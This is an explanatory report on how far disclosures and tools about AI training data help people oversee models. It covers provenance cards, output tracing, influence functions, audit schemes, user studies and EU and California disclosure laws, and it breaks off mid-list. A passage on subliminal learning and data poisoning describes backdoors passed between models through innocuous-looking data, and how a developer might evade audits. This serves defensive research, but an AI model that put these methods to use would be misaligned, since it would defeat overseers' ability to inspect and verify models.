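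For oversight, the loss of the original sources is a bigger problem than a wrong licence, which puts a developer at legal risk but does little to explain a model's errors. Creators repackage one another's datasets, and people who assemble large collections usually cite the earlier papers without listing where the text first came from. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to recover the sources, and 7 percent of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not named. The ages of the children in the COVID-19 datasets were lost in the same way.

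The group's remedy is a data provenance card, a file that software compiles from structured records of each dataset's sources, creators, licences and languages. When developers combine datasets, they can join the cards. Automating the process gives up the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from creators, but a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets is unlikely to write a datasheet for each by hand. A deployer can learn from a card where the data came from, but the card is less likely to include a warning that the data are unsuitable for a particular use, because somebody has to think of the warning.

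### Statistics, search and full access

Dataset descriptions contain only what their writers thought worth mentioning. Hugging Face lists several tools that let outsiders investigate datasets themselves. One provides statistics on popular datasets and shows which words tend to occur near a chosen word, which can reveal social biases. Others map the topics in a dataset. The search index for ROOTS, the text collection used to train the language model BLOOM, lets users look up any phrase and read the passages that contain it, with sensitive details blacked out. But averages can hide small groups, and people can only search for problems they already suspect.

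Full access removes most of these limits for people with the skill and computing power to use it. Google at first released only a script for rebuilding C4, its collection of web text, so researchers needed considerable resources to get the data. The organisers of ROOTS give access to the full collection on request, depending on the research.

In December 2023, LAION-5B, a large open collection of images and captions, was found to contain more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. The image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on the collection. Outsiders could examine LAION-5B because it was open. But as Worth and colleagues recount, the Stanford researchers who investigated pointed out that it was hard to identify the other models that had used it, because developers disclosed so little about their data.

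Over several years, the largest developers came to disclose less about their training data. Google made the data for its T5 models fully reproducible in 2019, published a datasheet for PaLM in 2022 and described the data for PaLM 2 in a single sentence in 2023. Hugging Face suggests that companies saw their data as a competitive advantage, feared lawsuits or didn't want to do the work of disclosing it.

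### Matching an output to the training text

Even with full access, an overseer who doubts one sentence in a chatbot's answer can't read trillions of words to find where it came from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does a search of this kind in seconds. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these, the data amount to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

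1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest version of each, and leaves out stretches that cross from one sentence into the next or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It selects the most distinctive stretches. To do so, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch, so that long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the team's tests.
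3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer as a whole, and highlights the best matches in the strongest colour.

The search is fast, averaging about 4.5 seconds per answer, because the program has sorted the training text in advance. It takes the sequences of text that start at every position and puts them in dictionary order, so all the sequences that begin with the same phrase are next to one another. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary.

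In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. A user could open a training document with the same words, follow the link to the original web page and judge whether it was reliable. Many matches are less helpful. The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. A human expert had given similar ratings when evaluating an earlier version of the tool.

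Word-for-word matching also misses a lot. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, and in longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same method to a model's answers to moral questions. Of the words that matched the training data, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision itself. The decision was presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the gap. Still, an overseer who has to approve a decision would find almost no matching text in it to trace.

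### Estimating the influence of one example

A match shows that some words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. To test the cause directly, a developer could remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the output changed, but doing this for billions of documents would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses them to estimate how a model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if a given piece of text were added to the training data.

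The standard formula is:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- z is the training example. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on it, and ∇L(z, θ) is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter.
- f(θ) measures the output in question, usually as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. ∇f(θ) is the list of its slopes, and the raised T indicates that each of these is multiplied by the matching entry in the rest of the formula and the products added up.
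- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one example into a movement of the parameters. The same push moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply.

Adding another copy of z to a set of N training examples changes f by roughly the influence divided by N. For example, if a model has one parameter and 1,000 training examples, the slope of the loss on z is −0.5, the curvature is 2 and the slope of f is 4, then the influence is −4 × ½ × (−0.5) = 1. Another copy of z would therefore raise f, the log-probability of the output, by about 0.001.

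The formula relies on several approximations. It extrapolates in a straight line from the current parameters, although a model trained on different data might end up with very different ones. It also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, but developers of language models usually stop before then. Finally, nobody can calculate the full Hessian of a large model. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which the Hessian would be a table with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used EK-FAC, which replaces this table with combinations of much smaller ones.

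With this method, they found that the influence of a text fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the output. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. Two of the reasons they give are errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, both of which better methods might reduce. The third, more basic reason is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily come with a change in its behaviour, so an accurate estimate of the parameter change may still be a bad guide to how the model behaves.

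OLMoTrace finds training documents that match a model's output, but these aren't always the documents that influenced it. If a thousand web pages repeat the same sentence about the Space Needle, OLMoTrace will show up to ten of them, but the model would probably have written the sentence even if any one of those pages had been missing from its training data. A model could also learn a fact from a French article and later state it in English, using hardly any of the same words. Liu and colleagues chose matching because influence functions require too much computation for trillions of tokens, and they assume that similar text is likely to have been influential. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence for it.

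Researchers can test methods for tracing a model's answers to its training data if they control what the model learns. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on a known set of article abstracts and keep only the questions that it answers correctly afterwards but not before. The cause of each new correct answer must therefore be in the abstracts. No such before-and-after comparison exists for most of what a commercial chatbot writes.

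### Whether outsiders can verify a developer's account

Everything so far assumes that the developer is telling the truth about its data. An outsider who suspects otherwise might try membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and compares it with the loss on similar texts that were not in its training data. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it.

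Tests that use a model's loss on a passage to judge whether it was in the training data have often done little better than guessing on the pre-training data of large language models. Developers usually train on most passages only once or a few times, so each has little effect on the model. The loss can also be low on a passage the model never trained on, because the passage is predictable or resembles other texts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that language models memorise a passage most strongly just after training on it, and less so as training goes on. An outsider with only the finished model therefore cannot measure memorisation at its peak.

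Choi and colleagues therefore propose that developers give a trusted auditor a record of the whole training run. They call the goal "proof of training data": a procedure that an honest developer will almost always pass and a developer who lies about the data will almost always fail. The record includes the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor could repeat the entire run, but a government that did this would need as much computing power as all developers together. Choi and colleagues suggest cheaper checks:

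- The auditor tests a small sample of the data for memorisation. At the checkpoint right after a batch of text, the model's loss on that text should drop compared with its loss on text held out of training. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the text or invented the checkpoint.
- The auditor looks for sudden jumps in the parameters, which may indicate undeclared data, and repeats the training for those stretches.
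- The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a code computed from the dataset itself. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

When applied to 1 percent of the data, the new checks require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the auditor repeats. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they detected when developers had joined two training runs together or claimed to have used more data than they had. They would not catch a developer who secretly added a modest amount of data at a few points, so they can't yet detect most copyright violations. They also don't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own examples as training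 proceeds. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in fine-tuning, so an auditor could verify the web text used to train a chatbot but not the later stage that did much to shape its answers.

The auditor in this scheme sees everything, which many companies would refuse to allow. Cryptographers are working on an alternative called a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the dataset without revealing it, and then proves mathematically that training on that dataset produced the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that lets auditors then request particular facts about the dataset and receive a proof with each answer. In principle, a hospital could learn how many children's scans a developer had used without seeing any of them.

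These proofs are slow to produce because the developer must encode every step of training in them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) judged them feasible only for useful but limited models. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that such a proof applies to the dataset the developer sealed, and that somebody must establish by other means that the data are authentic. The proof will still be valid if a label in the sealed data is wrong.

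*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes what may be the most practical system so far, tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every update, the software records a short fingerprint of the weights and of the data, and adds it to a signed chain that breaks if anyone edits it later. It also replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. The replay will miss a single false update 99 times out of 100, but the chance that it misses all of 500 false updates is less than 1 percent. In the largest test, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. It reliably detected secret additions of data, which the statistical checks of Choi and colleagues did not.

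Such a system could help with train-test overlap, because anyone with the finished weights and the certificate could check whether a test question was in the training data. But it assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, and a determined company might find a way to do so. It also can't check models that customers can reach only through the developer's online service, which include many of the most widely used ones. The largest model in the tests was small by current standards.

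### When honest, visible data are not enough

Two findings from 2025 show that seeing all the training data and verifying that they are complete may not be enough for an outsider to predict how a model will behave.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment on subliminal learning, by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats. They had it continue lists of numbers, for example "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The lists never mentioned cats, but when the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), models in other experiments have passed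 on more than preferences, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and the student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the link between a love of cats and a slight shift in the numbers arises from the accidents of a model's starting weights, not from meaning. On this account, a student with the same starting weights can pick up the trait from the shift, but for another model the shift is only noise. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of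 additional ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the original results.

Even so, this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model by reading its data, because a reviewer could read every list of numbers and find nothing wrong. Knowing the teacher's trait might not help much either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Developers often train on the outputs of other models. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, about 45 percent of the datasets with non-commercial or academic licences were synthetic.

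The trait does leave traces that software can detect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies it from the changes in the student's weights, without the training data, and cites other researchers who recovered it from the data by automated search. A description of the data could also help if it covered how the data were produced as well as what they contain. If a developer disclosed that a particular model had generated the examples and that its own model started from the same weights, an auditor would know to test for inherited traits.

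Souly and colleagues, cited by Liu and Sharma, found that a few hundred tampered documents can be enough to alter the behaviour of a large language model. Among the 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo model, 300 would be about one in ten million. No summary or set of statistics would reveal so few, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the datasheet questions on maintenance don't specifically address security. Liu and Sharma's system is designed to catch a developer who secretly adds such documents. It would not protect a developer who unknowingly collected them from the web, because the developer would declare them with everything else and the certificate would be valid.

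## Whether people judge outputs better when shown the training data

Even a complete and honest account of the training data helps oversight only if people use it to judge outputs better. Researchers have shown people facts about a system's data, but most then asked how much people trusted the system. More trust is good only if the system deserves it.

### Trust, understanding and correct reliance

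Trust is a person's confidence in a system and willingness to act on its outputs. Understanding means knowing something true about the system, such as which patients its training data left out. Correct reliance means accepting the system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, which is an overseer's job.

People can come to trust a system more while getting worse at catching its errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The officer accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, handling 70 cases correctly. The lender then provides a reassuring description of the training data, and the officer accepts 76 of the right outputs but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones. The officer now handles 78 cases correctly, because most outputs were right to begin with, but catches only a fifth as many errors. Researchers could not use a questionnaire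 about trust to tell this officer from one who had learned to spot mistakes. To measure correct reliance, they need outputs that they know to be right or wrong, and they must count the two kinds separately.

### Facts about the data change how much people trust a system

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned the datasheet, a format meant for developers, into a set of screens for ordinary users. The screens covered how the developers had collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, its recommended uses, potential issues such as error rates, and general information. After trying an early version on 17 people, they dropped the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants understood but didn't find useful.

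Of the 27 participants in the main study, nine counted as experts, eight had a background in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. A single course in machine learning was enough to count as an expert. Each participant read about four imaginary systems and looked through the screens for each. The screens for a bail system and a system that recognises facial expressions showed small samples, lopsided demographics and known problems. Those for a university admissions system and a system that identifies speakers showed fairly balanced data. Median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. Perceived fairness was 22.5 and 17.5 respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28.

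People sensibly placed less trust in the systems with flawed training data. Some of the difference may have come from the systems themselves, because the flawed data always belonged to the bail and facial expression systems, which people might have distrusted anyway. Anik and Bunt also had no comparison group that read about the systems without seeing the screens.

In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants said that the contents of the screens affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more merely because the information was disclosed. Eighteen named demographics as the most influential part. One expert said that an applicant from India who was rejected by the admissions system might see that Indians made up only 1 percent of the data and suspect that the model had not learned enough about people like him.

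Experts and non-experts gave similar ratings, though the researchers could easily have missed a difference because the groups were so small. In the interviews, four of the nine experts worried that people without training would struggle with the screens. None of the non-experts shared this worry, and nearly all participants said the screens were easy to follow. Three experts also said they couldn't judge a system's fairness without knowing the factors behind its decisions, while non-experts made no specific requests like this.

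All of this evidence is self-reported. Nobody tested whether participants had understood the data correctly, and participants never had to accept or reject an output. Anik and Bunt call for objective measures to supplement questionnaires in their workshop paper *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (2021). They also point out that studies of real systems require documentation of those systems' data, so the shortage of disclosure makes it harder to find out whether disclosure works.

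### More information about the same models

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) describes a small study that shows how much trust can change when the models stay the same. Twenty students with machine learning experience reviewed screenshots from a program that builds models automatically. The program had produced four models for deciding loan applications. Every student reviewed a basic packet, which included the models' performance figures, and an extended packet. The extended packet added charts of how the values in the training data were distributed for ten students, and a diagram of how the program turned the original data into new inputs for the other ten.

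Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic packet and 4.1 with the extended one, and self-rated understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Only three of the 20 students would have deployed any of the models after reading the basic packet, compared with 16 after reading the extended one. Drozdal and colleagues did not assess whether the models were good enough to deploy, so we can't tell from their study whether the additions helped students overcome excessive caution or persuaded most of them to approve poor models.

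The charts of the training data were also no more persuasive than the diagram. Seven of the ten students who saw the charts would have deployed a model, compared with nine of the ten who saw the diagram. This difference could easily be due to chance. Students may have been responding more to the amount of information than to its content.

The students also ranked 27 pieces of information by how important they were for trust. Performance figures came first, and charts of the training data were in the top six. How the program split the data into training and test sets came 24th, although a test score means little if the two sets overlap. Asking people what they need to trust a model may therefore be a poor way to find out what they need to judge it.

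### Trust that outlasts visible errors

A good impression of the training data could also make people too slow to react when a system goes wrong. For *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) recruited 430 people online and showed them a supposed AI system for reading emotions from faces. There was no AI, as they told participants afterwards. About half the participants saw a sample of training images with correct labels, and the rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong. Some participants then saw no outputs, some saw four correct ones, and others saw the system classify two White faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly.

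People noticed the bad labels, rating the labels' accuracy at 6.1 out of 7 when all were correct and 1.8 when half were wrong. The labels also affected their trust in the system's competence. Among participants who had seen four correct outputs, trust was about 4.6 out of 7 for those who found the data least credible and about 5.8 for those who found it most credible. That seems reasonable, since four outputs are weak evidence and training on bad labels is a good reason for doubt.

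After participants saw the biased outputs, their trust in the system's competence was about 3.6 whatever they thought of the data, but their willingness to act on its judgements still depended on the labels. Chen and Sundar estimate that seeing correct labels raised this willingness by 1.4 to 1.8 points out of 7, even among people who had just seen the system get both Black faces wrong. They warn that this could lead to automation bias. They measured willingness with three questionnaire items, so the result shows only what people said they would do.

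The experiment also made the quality of the labels unusually easy to judge. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in test sets are wrong. If a training set had an error rate of 3.3 percent, about half of all random samples of 20 images would contain no wrong labels. A user who saw one of those samples would learn very little about the quality of the remaining labels.

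### People who look at the data and miss the problem

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar asked whether people notice when race and emotion are correlated in a training set. They ran three online experiments with 769 participants in total, again using a prototype that reads emotions from faces. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the materials. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces. The third used these conditions, their opposites, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. It included equal numbers of Black and white participants.

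The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias in the data and relied on the system's performance when they could see it. Black participants were more likely to detect a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black. This question measured understanding more than trust, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the data and could check whether participants noticed.

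The result seems to conflict with Anik and Bunt's interviews, in which 12 of 27 participants said that the demographic charts gave them a clear picture of possible biases. The most likely explanation is that Anik and Bunt gave participants the percentages, while Chen, Jang and Sundar showed theirs faces and left them to find the pattern.

Ordinary demographic charts might not have helped, though. Suppose a training set has 100 faces, of which 50 are white and happy and 50 are Black and sad. Charts by race and by emotion would each show an even split. The problem would appear only in a table that breaks down emotion by race, just as the problem in Zech and colleagues' study appeared only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. The set of 100 faces would also count as diverse, and saying so could even make matters worse. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with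 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the labellers were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust.

### Whether a general fact can settle a single case

People miss patterns in raw training data, but a specialist can find a pattern and state it plainly, as in "The training data included nobody under 18." A radiologist can apply that without knowing anything about machine learning, so facts about training data need not be too technical for most overseers. The objection that these facts are too general to bear on a particular output is harder to answer.

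It is harder for an overseer to judge a single output from a description of the training data, because a description of 40,000 scans applies equally to every output the tool produces. But a general fact about the data can still settle a single case if it changes whom the overseer should believe.

The CT tool described earlier was right on 95 percent of adults' scans and 60 percent of children's. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 90 percent of adults' scans and 85 percent of children's, and that the radiologist and the tool make mistakes independently. When they disagree about whether an adult has a bleed, the tool is right about 68 percent of the time, so the radiologist has good reason to reconsider. When they disagree about a child, the radiologist is right about 79 percent of the time and should usually keep the original judgment.

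If the developer had neither trained nor tested the tool on children, nobody would know the 60 percent figure. The radiologist could still see from the patient's record that this patient was unlike those the tool had done well on, and would have no reason to defer to it.

A fact about the training data helps an overseer judge an output when the overseer can tell whether it applies to the case and has better evidence to use. The fact that the health-risk algorithm was trained on costs applies to every patient, so a doctor who knows it should not take a low score as a sign of good health. The 1 percent figure in the Indian applicant's case is less decisive because it could mean 5,000 people in a dataset of 500,000, which might be plenty, or five in a dataset of 500. One of the beginners in Anik and Bunt's study made a similar point and wanted to know the sample size first.

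In most cases, no single fact about the training data shows whether an output is right. When the patient is an ordinary adult, a description of the data will not help the radiologist identify the 5 wrong outputs in every 100. The radiologist needs information about the particular output, which is what the experts who asked for the factors behind a decision wanted.

Even when a fact is decisive, the overseer may not be the best person to tell. If the hospital prevents the tool from being used on children, radiologists don't have to remember not to use it on them. Anik and Bunt suggest that researchers study the people who buy systems for organisations. Their participants, like those in the other experiments, judged imaginary or unfamiliar systems and were not responsible for any patients or customers.

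### How often the public could find out what data were involved

People can only use information about training data if it is available to them. In Worth and colleagues' study of AI incidents, 29 of the 54 systems had no identifiable model, and another nine had an identifiable model but no public information on any of the ten points about its data that the researchers looked for. The public could learn none of these points for 38 systems, or 70 percent.

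Most of the models that the researchers could identify were chatbots and image generators, which companies advertise by name. The 29 systems without an identifiable model included seven for autonomous driving, five for facial recognition and five for recommendations. People misidentified by one of these facial recognition systems would have good reason to ask whose faces it was trained on, but they could not find out which model it used. Meta publishes "system cards" for many of its recommendation systems, but these tend to mention "multiple models" without naming them.

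These figures are rough. A single researcher did the sampling and scoring, used only public documents in English and did not ask the companies for corrections. The incidents came from news reports, which over-represent large companies. But the scoring was generous, because a model earned a point for any significant information, even if incomplete. None of the ten points specifically covered the demographics of the people in the data, which Anik and Bunt's participants had found most useful. A model could therefore have scored ten out of ten even if a hospital could not tell whether the training data included any children.

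## Laws that require public summaries of training data

Worth and colleagues measured disclosure only for AI systems that had appeared in incident reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader and scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each defining what a company must disclose to satisfy it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers collected information on the other six themselves, using AI agents to help search and reviewing everything the agents found.

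Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover where the data came from, such as the five largest sources of licensed, human-made and synthetic data. Three cover how the company processed the data. The other five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the company describes it in enough detail for someone to rebuild it. A separate indicator covers train-test overlap, which no company disclosed enough about.

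The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least.

Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had fewer company reports to work from. In 2024 every company they scored submitted one, often with information it had never published before, but in 2025 some, including Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points, did not. The scores are therefore better evidence of low disclosure in 2025 than of the size of the fall. Some companies did stop disclosing information, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

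The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, who may be better able to demand information than users of a free chatbot. But Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest, and they suggest that governments consider intervening, as the EU and California already have.

### The EU's template

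Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers of free, open models must publish one too.

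| Part of the template | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model | Who developed it, which versions the summary covers, which earlier model it builds on, and when it entered the EU market |
| Overall data | Whether the data include text, images, audio or video, how much of each (in one of three ranges), the types of content, the languages and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
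| Licensed data | Whether the developer has commercial licences from rightsholders, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if these are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The names and behaviour of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
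| User data | Whether the developer trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and information about any other models that did |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as scanned documents or labels from hired workers |
| Processing | How the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

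A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its kind. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, and a small one 1,000.

The European Commission varied the level of detail required in the summaries to protect trade secrets. A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive only has to state that it holds licences and that they cover text. The Commission justifies this on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreement. The newspaper therefore already knows about the deal, but a hospital that uses the model can't learn about it from the summary.

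The size ranges are also broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the developer of the largest OLMo model, with 4.6 trillion, would tick the same box as a developer with a thousandth as much. Developers don't have to disclose how much of the data came from each source. A Finnish agency could learn that a model's training data included Finnish, but not whether Finnish made up 5 percent or 0.01 percent of the text. Developers need to describe regional or demographic features of the data only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

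The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it took effect. They may leave gaps in the summaries for these older models if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must state and justify the gaps. A company that modifies another developer's model describes only the data it added and names the original model, so a buyer may have to read several summaries to learn about one product's training data.

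The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers have published in Europe

In March 2026 the largest developers had still published nothing that followed the template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only a few summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and graded five of them. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model that got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. The researchers suspected that OpenAI, Google and xAI, which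 had published none, were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet fine them.

Many more summaries appeared as that year ended. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from 7 August, reports that the lab found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. Only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, had published a summary. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. (This may be legal if Sol builds on Luna without differing much from it.)

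The lab graded 38 of the summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. These grades are preliminary and reflect one group's reading of the law, but many of the faults are easy to check:

- The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documentation for its models.
- Google covered whole families of models in one document. Anthropic and Mistral published a summary for each model, and these often showed important differences within a family.
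- No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this, and some did not name their crawlers. A website owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't block it.
- Some wording committed the developer to nothing. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content.
- Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which version.

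Leaving out the dataset's version matters because a developer that takes its web text from Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains in it. Outsiders could search the same archive and list the domains themselves, but only if they knew which version the developer used.

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending formal information requests to more than 30 companies. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, these companies had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The lab's figure of 20 counts models, so it does not conflict with this number. The briefing dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so at least some must have gone out earlier. If a company's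 answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, if the public in California can use them. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the topics that the summary must address:

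1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
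9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB2013 goes further than the EU template in requiring developers to explain what the data are for and why they cleaned them. But it contains no template, no list of domains and no definition of "high-level". It also has no penalty of its own, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The California Department of Justice has requested money to do this, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

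The first disclosures were brief. OpenAI sorted the data for all its systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It said it had started collecting data around 2018. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's disclosure as general too, though OpenAI's was especially general.

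A hospital choosing between two of OpenAI's models could not use the company's Californian disclosure to tell them apart. It could learn more from Anthropic's European summaries, which each describe a single model. It could not find out from either source how much medical text a model was trained on or how old that text was.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It published its own disclosure the next day. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

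Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found xAI's trade secret claims too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described what AI companies generally do, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. The judge was also not persuaded that the law was too vague. He noted that the twelve topics clarify the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

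The argument about free speech is harder to settle, because American courts have three tests for laws that compel a company to publish information. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
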